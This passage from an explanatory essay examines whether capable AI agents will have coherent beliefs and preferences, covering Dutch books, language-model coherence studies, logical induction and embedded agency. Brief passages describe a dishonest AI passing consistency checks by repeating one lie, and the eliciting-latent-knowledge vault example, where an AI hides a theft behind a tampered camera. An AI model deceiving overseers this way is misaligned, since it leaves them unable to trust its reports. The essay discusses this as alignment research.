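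Money-pump arguments are supposed to fill this gap, but as *There are no coherence theorems* points out, they rely on substantive assumptions that might be false. Philosophers also usually use them to argue that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom. Predicting that advanced AI systems *will* satisfy it requires evidence about how such systems come to exist.

One of the axioms, completeness, requires an agent to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between holidays in Rome and Oslo, even when one comes with an extra £10. If it has Rome plus £10, it might swap that for Oslo, then swap Oslo for Rome without the £10, leaving it £10 worse off. But it can avoid this loss and still have incomplete preferences if it refuses any option that is worse than one it has already given up.

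Beliefs can have similar gaps. The Dutch book argument assumes that an agent will buy or sell a bet at a single fair price. Suppose its credence in rain is a range from 0.5 to 0.6. It will pay at most 50p for the £1 bet on rain and accept no less than 60p to sell it. For the bet on dry weather, its limits are 40p and 50p. The two bets together always pay £1, and the agent would pay at most 90p to buy both and accept no less than £1.10 to sell both, so neither trade guarantees a loss. An agent can therefore avoid a Dutch book without having a precise credence for every proposition.

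Another gap, according to the philosopher Adam Bales in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), is that nobody has given a money-pump argument for the axiom of continuity. Roughly, this axiom requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for the sake of a better one. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of some disaster, and just as much to remove a risk of 0.01% or one in a billion. This is strange, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it isn't guaranteed to lose.

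### Coherent by what standard?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection in 2018, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the ground. If its utility function gives 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the creature maximizes expected utility perfectly. Likewise, the taxi passenger might enjoy going round in circles. Knowing only that an agent is coherent therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour.

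One could try to exclude such goals by requiring the agent to care only about the state of the world at a given moment. The taxi passenger would then gain nothing from the trip. Ngo, who broadly agrees with Shah, points out that this would also exclude some sensible goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at any one moment might not show whether they succeeded. Wentworth (2024) explicitly adopts such a restriction in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, considering only values over the state of the world at some final time.

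The same problem affects beliefs. If an agent might enjoy losing money, its willingness to pay £1.10 for the two weather bets doesn't show that its credences add up to 1.1. To find incoherent beliefs, observers need either an assumption about what the agent wants or a direct report of its credences. Most tests on language models rely on such reports. If an agent states credences of 0.6 and 0.5 for the two outcomes, unusual tastes can't explain away the incoherence.

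Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, replies to Shah that coherence can make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. On this view, an agent is incoherent if its actual beliefs and preferences conflict, even if an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. For example, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence, but if it wants a good membership and more money, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change.

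This is a good reply to the view that Shah's point makes coherence irrelevant to prediction, but it does not establish how often an agent will notice the conflict or how hard it will try to resolve it.

### How much pressure optimization exerts

Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists conditions under which an agent would correct its own incoherent preferences. The agent must be able to detect the problem, face a realistic chance of loss large enough to make fixing the problem a priority, want to avoid that loss, and be able to change itself. The pressure towards coherence could be so weak that it is often irrelevant. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution haven't made people coherent about the Allais gambles.

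Bales argues that avoiding every possible money pump probably isn't worth the effort. A vulnerability does little harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means. Real exploitation also usually relies on other methods, such as lies, threats or better information about the stock market, and coherent preferences don't protect against those. Removing incoherence also uses computation and training that could have made the agent better at something else.

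Company boards illustrate the trade-off. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so its preferences are circular, like the taxi passenger's. Boards still vote this way despite intense competition between companies, presumably because circular preferences rarely do companies much harm or because voting has other advantages.

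Bales concludes that optimization probably pushes agents towards coherence without making them fully coherent. The effect should be strongest in situations the agent often faces or in which others are likely to exploit it. This conclusion is weaker than Yudkowsky's claim but still useful for prediction. For example, an AI that trades shares all day would have more reason to have coherent credences about share prices than about medieval history.

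Training can also favour coherence when nobody is there to exploit the agent. Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty equal to the square of its error on each question. With credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather, its total penalty is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 if it rains and 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 if it doesn't. Changing the credences to 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1, lowers the penalty in both cases, to 0.405 and 0.605. Training on forecasting accuracy should therefore tend to make forecasts coherent. But the improvement here is only 0.005, which other errors could easily outweigh.

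*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses a guaranteed improvement of this kind to measure inconsistency, for example between a forecast for an event and one for its negation. According to Andrews, a later study found that reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced these inconsistencies, although the reward did not include consistency. This is direct evidence that training for success can remove some incoherence as a side effect.

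### A lemma changes the answer

A very capable agent still can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. In Yudkowsky's example, A is a theorem and B is a lemma, an intermediate result that makes A easier to prove. By the rules of probability, A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. But the agent might answer 0.3 when asked for its credence in A, then 0.5 when asked about A and B together, because the mention of B suggests a proof.

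The agent need not contradict itself at any one moment, because its credence in A may also have risen to 0.5 or more by the second answer. But the two answers together break the rule, even though the agent learned nothing new about the outside world. Someone could have made money from this by buying a £1 bet on A from the agent for 30p and later selling the agent a £1 bet on both A and B for 50p. They would be at least 20p better off whatever turned out to be true.

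Yudkowsky suggests two ways to allow for such cases. The first is that there may be a standard of coherence for agents with limited computing power, including a theory of uncertainty about logic, and that advanced agents will meet it. He finds this plausible but says that not knowing what the standard would contain leaves a large gap in the argument. He therefore relies on the second, more modest claim that people won't be able to predict any large violation in advance, since the agent could also find anything they could find easily.

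That claim needs qualifying when people start with information that takes a lot of work to derive. A mathematician who already has a proof knows which lemma to mention, and can predict that mentioning it will raise the agent's credence in the theorem. The agent might need years to find the lemma, so the mathematician can predict an error that the agent can't easily remove. Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing for errors that people predict from an agent's general habits, such as reacting too weakly to evidence.

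### Do larger language models update more coherently?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, looked for this habit in language models. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They measured the probability a model gave to each name before and after this sentence, and the probability it gave to the sentence after each name. If the model gave the sentence eight times the probability after "Jane Austen" as after "William Shakespeare", its odds on Austen should rise eightfold after the sentence, by Bayes' rule.

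Their main measure is the correlation between the logarithms of the changes a model should make and the changes it does make, across 6,460 comparisons. They also report the slope of the line relating the two, which would be 1 if the model updated exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 to 1.61 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.33 |
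| Pythia | 0.21 to 12.0 | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.34 to 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 to 10.3 | 0.59 to 0.69 | 0.30 to 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 to 8.03 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.38 to 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 to 14.8 | 0.67 to 0.74 | 0.39 to 0.48 |

In each row, the first figure is for a small model and the second for a larger one. The correlation rose in every family, and across all the models tested it closely tracked the logarithm of the parameter count (r = 0.91). But every model updated too little on the evidence. At the larger Llama model's slope of 0.46, evidence that should multiply the odds by eight would typically multiply them by about 2.6.

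A model could have a perfect correlation and still make every update half the size it should be on this logarithmic scale, so the main measure can't show that a model is safe from the bookmaker who exploited the doctor. The test itself may partly explain the weak reactions, because the evidence sentences were much less probable than the names, and the slope was lowest for the least probable sentences. Imran and colleagues also tested only models of up to about 15 billion parameters, all trained solely to predict text. They cite an earlier study that found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and suspect that its result differs from theirs because it measured the size of errors instead of a correlation.

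More recent work suggests that reasoning before answering makes a large difference. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented proteins and laboratory tests, gave models all the relevant probabilities, and asked them to identify a protein from a series of test results. Every model they tried soon departed far from the correct posterior when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. When recent models reasoned step by step, they came close to the correct posterior, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins about as well as an ideal Bayesian.

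In a harder version, the exact calculation was intractable. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but without a way to run code, it either invented simulation results or used crude approximations. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the correct posterior. This supports the premise that capable agents remove errors when the remedy takes little computation. However, the models were explicitly asked for a posterior and given the probabilities they needed, while an agent forming an opinion about a colleague's honesty receives no such instructions.

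### Erratic answers and contradictory answers

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use "incoherence" in a different sense, to mean the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts. They asked each question at least 30 times and split the error into bias (the error of the average answer) and variance around that average. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and close to 1 for a model that picks a different answer each time but is right on average.

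Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which explains some of this. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still much less consistent and about equally accurate.

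Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when a larger model is less erratic overall. For example, a small model with an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 25%. A larger model with an error of 0.10, of which 0.05 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 50%, even though its bias and variance are both lower.

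This measure and the Dutch book test can give opposite results. A model that always answers 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather has no variance, but its credences are incoherent. Another model might answer 0.7 and 0.3 in one conversation and 0.4 and 0.6 in the next. Each pair is coherent, yet a bookmaker could sell it a bet on rain when its credence was high and buy the bet back when it was low. The bookmaker would only need to predict that the answers would keep varying. Averaging many answers reduces this problem. In one experiment with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same.

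### Betting against current models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence by the profit a bookmaker could guarantee. They gave 15 models a share's returns over the last 60 days and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate conversation. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the combined range. A bookmaker could guarantee a profit of about 1.1p per £1 staked by buying bets on the two smaller ranges and selling a bet on the combined one, with a third of the total stake on each.

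The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2p per £1 for GPT-OSS-120B to 20p for Mistral Small 3.2. These figures also give the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, which on average meant moving each of GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities by at most 0.2 percentage points and each of Mistral's by at most 20. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

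General capability predicted coherence less reliably. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent on this task than much newer and more capable models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar chose it for their detailed tests because it seemed especially coherent in early trials. The ranking might also change with other kinds of question.

The model gave identical answers across five attempts 95% of the time, so its remaining incoherence came mostly from stable answers. The incoherence also depended on details that should have been irrelevant. It rose when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, and rose much more when they said their gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. It almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in a single prompt.

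Filbry and colleagues found a similar difference with questions about future events. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every model violated each tested rule of probability more than half of the time. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one case out of 30. The models could apply the rules when they could see their earlier answers. Whether this makes a model coherent depends on what counts as the agent. The recent models do well if each conversation is a separate agent, but if the model is one agent taking part in all of them, its beliefs contradict each other across conversations.

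Other tests suggest that models avoid the best-known errors more reliably than less familiar ones. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether five models would give two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, never made this error, and the worst made it 10% of the time. But when a probability should only rise or only fall as some quantity increases, all five models got the direction wrong in 28% to 33% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did no better on these questions than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

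People can therefore still predict specific kinds of incoherence in recent models. This shows that a model can be very capable at other things before training removes errors that are easy to find and fix. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's conclusion, which is about agents that have undergone much stronger optimization.

### Relying on coherence in a safe design

Yudkowsky lists several ways in which a powerful agent might be an exception to the argument. Its makers might make it powerful by running a fixed set of algorithms with enormous computing power, and prevent it from changing itself or building successors. Some unusual minds might be highly optimized but still depart from probability theory in ways people could recognize. There might also be something better than probability theory, still undiscovered, and an agent that used it could look incoherent to us without making a mistake.

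For these reasons, he writes that coherence "should not be a load bearing premise" of a safe method for developing AI unless there are further safeguards. For example, suppose a company questions an AI in many separate conversations and treats any contradiction as a sign of lying. An honest but incoherent AI would cause false alarms, while a dishonest but coherent one could pass by telling the same lie every time.

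A design that needs an agent to stay incoherent would also be fragile, because the incoherence would have to survive both the agent's training and any changes the agent made to itself. Yudkowsky thinks this might be possible, though difficult.

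## Logical uncertainty, self-reference and worlds larger than the model

Training can remove many of an agent's contradictory answers, but greater capability alone doesn't make all of the standard model's assumptions true. An ideal Bayesian knows everything that follows from its beliefs, acts on its surroundings from outside, and starts with the truth among its hypotheses. A physical agent has limited time to think and lives in the world it is trying to model, along with other agents who may be modelling it.

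### Knowing everything that follows

Suppose an agent has to predict a computer's output. The agent may be unsure because the output depends on a coin toss it hasn't seen. Or it may know exactly which program is running, such as one that calculates the 87,653rd digit of π, but not have worked out the result. The agent can work out the digit just by thinking for longer, but it has to look at the coin to learn how it landed.

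*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to show that probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit. If A implies B, a coherent agent's credence in B must be at least as high as its credence in A. If the digit is a 7, every statement implies that it is a 7, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

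Bayesian networks have the same gap. In the dinner-party network, the tables imply that a random guest list obeys every rule with probability 2/8. A host who hasn't counted the lists is uncertain about this number, but the network has nodes only for the guests and the rules, not for the result of the count. Inference is NP-hard in general, so even a very capable agent will be uncertain about what some of its own large networks imply.

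One response, which the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967, is to relax the rule so that an agent's credence in B must be at least as high as its credence in A only once the agent has established that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this leaves open what the agent's credences should be before it finds the proof.

In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber connected logical omniscience with a puzzle about old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. When Einstein showed that general relativity explained the shift, physicists counted this as strong evidence for his theory. But if a physicist is already certain of some evidence e, then p(e) = 1 and p(H | e) = p(H) for every hypothesis H, so conditioning on e can't raise a Bayesian's credence in any hypothesis.

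Garber answered that the physicist learns that the theory implies the known orbit. Suppose she gives the theory a credence of 0.2. She thinks the calculation will match the orbit with probability 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.1 if it is false. A match raises her credence to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69. This is a sensible update, but a logically omniscient agent could never make it. Garber's answer also doesn't explain where the 0.9 and 0.1 come from.

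An agent might instead start with rough credences about mathematics and conditionalize on each theorem as it finds a proof. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this works badly. No program can compute credences that agree with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, so the agent's starting credences can't include any correct hypothesis. As it conditionalizes on more theorems, its credences may swing wildly instead of settling.

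### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues replace coherence with a weaker standard, the logical induction criterion. They treat the agent's credences as prices. Each day, the agent posts a price for every sentence in some formal language and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences.

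The agent deals with traders, which are strategies for buying and selling. A trader must compute its trades for day n in time polynomial in n. It exploits the agent if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without bound, where the possible outcomes on each day are those that the proofs so far haven't ruled out. An agent that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

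Suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the theorem prover publishes a proof on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day has risked $4.50 by the end of day 9. From day 10, each new share costs 50 cents and is certainly worth $1. The trader then gains 50 cents a day forever, so the agent isn't a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but nobody can prove either one. If their prices are 20 cents and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for a total of $5 and hold shares worth at least $10.

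The criterion is less strict than the Dutch book test, which rules out any guaranteed loss. A logical inductor can lose 20p to someone who mentions a useful lemma between two bets, as in the earlier example, but it can't keep losing money forever to a strategy that is quick to compute.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet the criterion. Their algorithm sets each day's prices in three steps.

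1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all the quick trading strategies, so that it considers one more trader each day.
2. It limits how much each trader can lose and combines them all into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

If any trader on the list could exploit these prices, the combined trader could too, and the third step prevents that.

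In the long run, the price of every sentence is guaranteed to settle down, and the final prices obey all the rules of probability, with $1 for every theorem and nothing for every contradiction. Logical inductors also learn patterns before anyone proves the individual cases. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. For large enough n, a logical inductor will be nearly certain by day n that the program's nth output is one of these numbers, even if running the program takes far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. If no quick method can predict the digits of π, a logical inductor's credence on day n that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10% as n grows.

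The criterion guarantees very little at any finite time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to assign a given theorem at least a given probability, such as 99%. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any sentence is provable, by searching for a proof while tracking the sentence's probability. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its probability converges to a value below 1 and eventually is lower than a theorem's could be at that time. But no program can decide in general which sentences are provable.

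A logical inductor also remains one if its prices are changed on a finite number of days. An agent could assign nonsensical credences for the first million days and still meet the criterion, so no finite record of its credences could establish whether it does. The algorithm has what Garrabrant and colleagues call "abysmal runtime", and it can't prioritize the questions that matter for a decision. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) therefore presents logical induction as a partial solution. Logical induction is a precise candidate for the standard of coherence missing from Yudkowsky's argument about capable agents, but it doesn't let us predict what a particular agent will believe next year.

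### Choosing from inside the world

The usual way of computing the effect of an intervention, such as pressing the burglar alarm's test button, treats the decision to intervene as coming from outside the network. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who is part of the environment she is trying to change. Alexei can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy's decision is part of her environment and has causes, like any other fact about it.

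This makes even a trivial choice puzzling. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and already knows that it will take the $5. It has zero credence that it will take the $10, so the probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own program is always in this position, because its choice follows from the program.

Demski and Garrabrant also describe a program that takes the $5 because of a valid proof. The program looks for proofs about how much it would get from each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the sentence "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

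1. If S has a proof, the program will find it, given enough time, and take the $5.
2. S is then true. The program does get $5, and in standard logic an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true.
3. The program can prove both of these steps, so it can prove that if S has a proof, S is true.
4. According to a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any sentence for which one can prove this also has a proof. The program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

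People have no trouble taking the $10, so this model of choice must leave out something they do. An agent might avoid the problem by occasionally acting at random and observing the results. But a random action can have different consequences from a planned one when others can predict the agent's plans. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. The interviewer might overlook a tiny chance that the agent would steal at random, but wouldn't hire it if it planned to steal.

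Löb's theorem can also help agents that model each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Levine suggests that logical induction could give an agent a degree of confidence in its opponent before it has found any proof.

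Credences about one's own credences can also produce paradoxes. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. It is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require trades to change continuously with the price, which guarantees a price at which traders neither buy nor sell.

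If two agents try to predict each other by running each other's programs, neither will ever finish. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids this problem. An agent can ask it whether a program will output 1 with more than a certain probability, even if that program consults the same oracle. The oracle prevents contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. Demski and Garrabrant regard it as a very general solution to the problem of agents predicting each other, but the agents in this theory still have unlimited computing power and are logically omniscient.

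### Two calculators with one answer

Uncertainty about logic also breaks the Markov condition in ordinary causal networks. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to display the answer to 678 × 987 at the same moment. Someone has inspected both, transistor by transistor, and trusts them to work. She hasn't done the multiplication, but a reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she assigns each a credence of 0.5.

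A causal network here might have arrows from the factory to each calculator and from each calculator to its display. Since she knows the complete state of both calculators, the Markov condition implies that the two displays are independent.

| Mongolia | Neptune | Credence from the network | Sensible credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669,186 | 669,186 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 669,186 | 669,168 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 669,168 | 669,186 | 0.25 | 0 |
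| 669,168 | 669,168 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Suppose someone offers her a bet for $2 that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168. One of these must happen, so the bet is guaranteed to make a profit of 10 cents. But the network gives it only a 0.75 probability of paying out, so an agent that relied on the network would value it at about $1.58 and turn it down.

A hidden cause, such as the severity of an infection, can also leave two effects correlated, but only until someone discovers it. There is nothing left to discover about the calculators' physical state, and no signal could travel between them in time. Their displays remain correlated because she is uncertain about a piece of arithmetic that affects what she expects each one to show.

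Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a latent node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. Each possible answer has a probability of 0.5, and the network then gives the sensible credences in the table. If she works out the answer on paper or sees it on a third calculator, she can update the node and predict both displays.

The same approach extends to unreliable calculators. A comment in the discussion *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* considers three, two showing 17 and one showing 18. If 17 and 18 are the only possible answers, equally probable at first, and each calculator independently shows the wrong one 10% of the time, the credence in 17 should rise to 0.9. The commenter finds it natural to treat the true answer as a cause of the three displays, but isn't sure this graph is correct.

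The extra node matters most when the computation is the agent's own decision. Suppose an agent and an exact copy of it play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. In an ordinary causal network, changing the agent's choice does not change the copy's, so defecting always gains $1,000. Yudkowsky instead uses one node for the computation that produces both choices. Changing that node changes both choices, so cooperating pays $1,000,000 and defecting pays $1,000. Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice does not affect the copy's.

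Yudkowsky's remedy doesn't specify how to set prior probabilities over the results of computations. He suggests asking a human mathematician for now. He also doesn't need to say much about how different computations relate, because his calculators all perform the same one, 678 × 987. A calculator working out 678 × 988 would need a different node, but its answer is 678 more, so learning either answer reveals the other. The two nodes should have an arrow between them, but nothing determines which way it should point, since nobody can experiment on a fact of arithmetic and neither fact comes first.

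For the same reason, it is unclear what intervening on such a node means. Setting the answer to 669,168 would describe a world in which 678 × 987 isn't 669,186. Yudkowsky claims only that uncertainty about the answer follows the same rules as uncertainty about a cause, not that an abstract answer changes the displays. This is a reasonable defence of using the graph for prediction, but it is less convincing when an agent uses the graph to choose, because the agent must then consider what would follow if its own program had an output that it doesn't in fact have.

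### A coin that alternates

The standard model also assumes realizability, which means that the agent assigns a nonzero prior probability to the process producing its observations. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero under conditionalization.

Suppose a coin always alternates between heads and tails. A learner treats the tosses as independent, with an unknown bias towards heads. Its Bayesian network has a latent node for the bias and an arrow from that node to each toss, but no arrows between tosses. At first, it considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally probable. After 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, it is about 95% sure that the bias lies between 0.49 and 0.51. It still gives heads a probability of about 0.5 on the next toss, although the previous toss determines the result. More tosses only make the learner more confident that the bias is one half.

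The missing arrows cause this failure because they give a prior of zero to the hypothesis that the coin alternates, starting with heads, and no evidence can raise a prior of zero. If the prior had been one in a million, the learner's credence in this hypothesis would have been about 0.8 after 20 tosses and above 0.999 after 30.

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved a general result about where such learners end up. Under certain conditions, a learner whose hypotheses are all false comes to put nearly all its credence on those closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. Berk's theorem concerns independent observations, but a similar calculation applies to the alternating coin. For a bias of θ, the average log loss per toss is

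−½ log θ − ½ log(1 − θ),

which is lowest when θ is 1/2. The learner's near-certainty therefore shows only that no other bias would fit better.

If two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the learner may never settle on one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only biases of 1/4 and 3/4. Each head triples the odds on 3/4, and each tail divides them by three. Whenever heads are ten ahead, the learner gives odds of 59,049 to 1 on a bias of 3/4. With probability 1, tails will later be ten ahead, the learner will be just as sure of 1/4, and it will keep switching between the two forever.

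Some guarantees hold without realizability. If a learner gives a hypothesis a prior of 1/1,000, its total log loss never exceeds that hypothesis's by more than log2(1,000), or about 10 bits, however long the sequence is and whatever produces it. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that the learner's probabilities may still be badly calibrated, and that its estimates of averages, latent variables and causal structure may all be wrong.

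This matters for proposals that rely on a Bayesian's estimates to keep an AI safe. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that a posterior converges on the true theory if the set of theories is countable and the true theory has positive prior probability. Convergence would help in judging whether an action is dangerous, but the result doesn't establish how quickly it happens.

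An agent inside the world has difficulty meeting this requirement. The usual ideal, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, assigns some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, but no program can run AIXI, so AIXI is larger than any environment it considers. Emmy is inside her environment and smaller than it, so a complete model of it would have to include a complete model of her. Adding computing power also gives her more to model, because the computer is part of the world.

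The size of the world alone doesn't rule out an accurate model. In Wentworth and Lorell's factorial example, a few lines describe an infinite causal graph, and Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent might know the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe. But such an agent could work out only a few of the consequences, so it would again face logical uncertainty. In practice it would have to rely on simpler models of things like tables and chairs, whose variables may not match those of a more detailed model or another agent's model.

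### Hypotheses that leave something open

One way to weaken realizability is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose every second coin toss repeats the one before it, while someone chooses the others however they like. It would be useful to learn this rule without modeling the person.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies this problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian method that considers every computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs higher priors. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that the ordinary version can fail to learn even this simple rule, though a modified version succeeds. Kusum proves that a version with a reflective oracle also learns the rule, because its hypotheses can refer to its own predictions.

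One such hypothesis uses the rule to predict every second toss and copies the predictor's own probabilities for the rest. The two have the same loss on the copied tosses, and the hypothesis has zero loss on the others. Since the predictor's total loss can exceed the hypothesis's by only a fixed amount, its total loss on the tosses that follow the rule is limited. Its probability for the correct outcome on those tosses must therefore approach 1, whatever the person does with the others. However, no computer can run a reflective oracle exactly.

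Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, applies a similar idea to decisions. Each hypothesis is roughly a set of probability distributions, like the range of probabilities for Ellsberg's unknown urn, and the agent judges each action by its worst expected result within the set. For example, a doctor's hypothesis might be that an injection cures between 50% and 70% of patients and a tablet cures between 55% and 60%, depending on factors that she doesn't model. She prescribes the tablet because its worst case is better. A Bayesian who considered every value in each range equally probable would prescribe the injection, because its expected cure rate is 60%, compared with 57.5% for the tablet.

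*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that, in the full theory, each element of these sets has an offset as well as a probabilistic part. The offset records the value at stake in outcomes that observations have since ruled out, so that the agent's later choices fit its earlier plans.

Most of the learning results so far concern bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs it doesn't know. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) replaces each option's single distribution with a set of distributions and proves limits on the agent's regret. It leaves open when an agent can run such a method efficiently, and how to extend the results to reinforcement learning, where actions also change the agent's situation. Work in 2026 addresses both questions. The reinforcement learning agents that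 outperformed classical ones in the worst case did so in a finite setting. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies how hard it is to learn which set is correct. It compares the learner with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, and acknowledges that this is an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight. In the doctor's case, a learner would meet this target by curing 55% of patients in the long run, even if the injection would have cured 70%.

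Infra-Bayesianism still assumes that one of the agent's sets contains the truth. This assumption is much easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability, but the resulting guarantees are weaker. For instance, the set of all possible sequences of coin tosses includes the alternating one. But an agent with only that set as its hypothesis would expect to lose every bet in the worst case, so it would never bet, even if the coin alternated.

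## The human's network and the AI's network in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Two agents can predict the same events with different variables, which makes it hard for people to find out what an AI knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. They look for a way to train the AI to tell people what it knows, because it may know that a thief has taken the diamond even though the camera still shows it. Researchers usually call the problem ELK, after the paper's title.

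### A diamond and a camera

The AI operates a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. It uses a neural network, the predictor, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people, or to a model trained to imitate their judgments. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A sequence that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake can look as good on video as one that keeps the diamond safe.

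Suppose theft has a probability of 0.1 and, independently, someone tampers with the camera with a probability of 0.05. A tampered camera always shows the diamond, and an untampered one shows what is there. The probabilities are the same as in the burglar alarm example.
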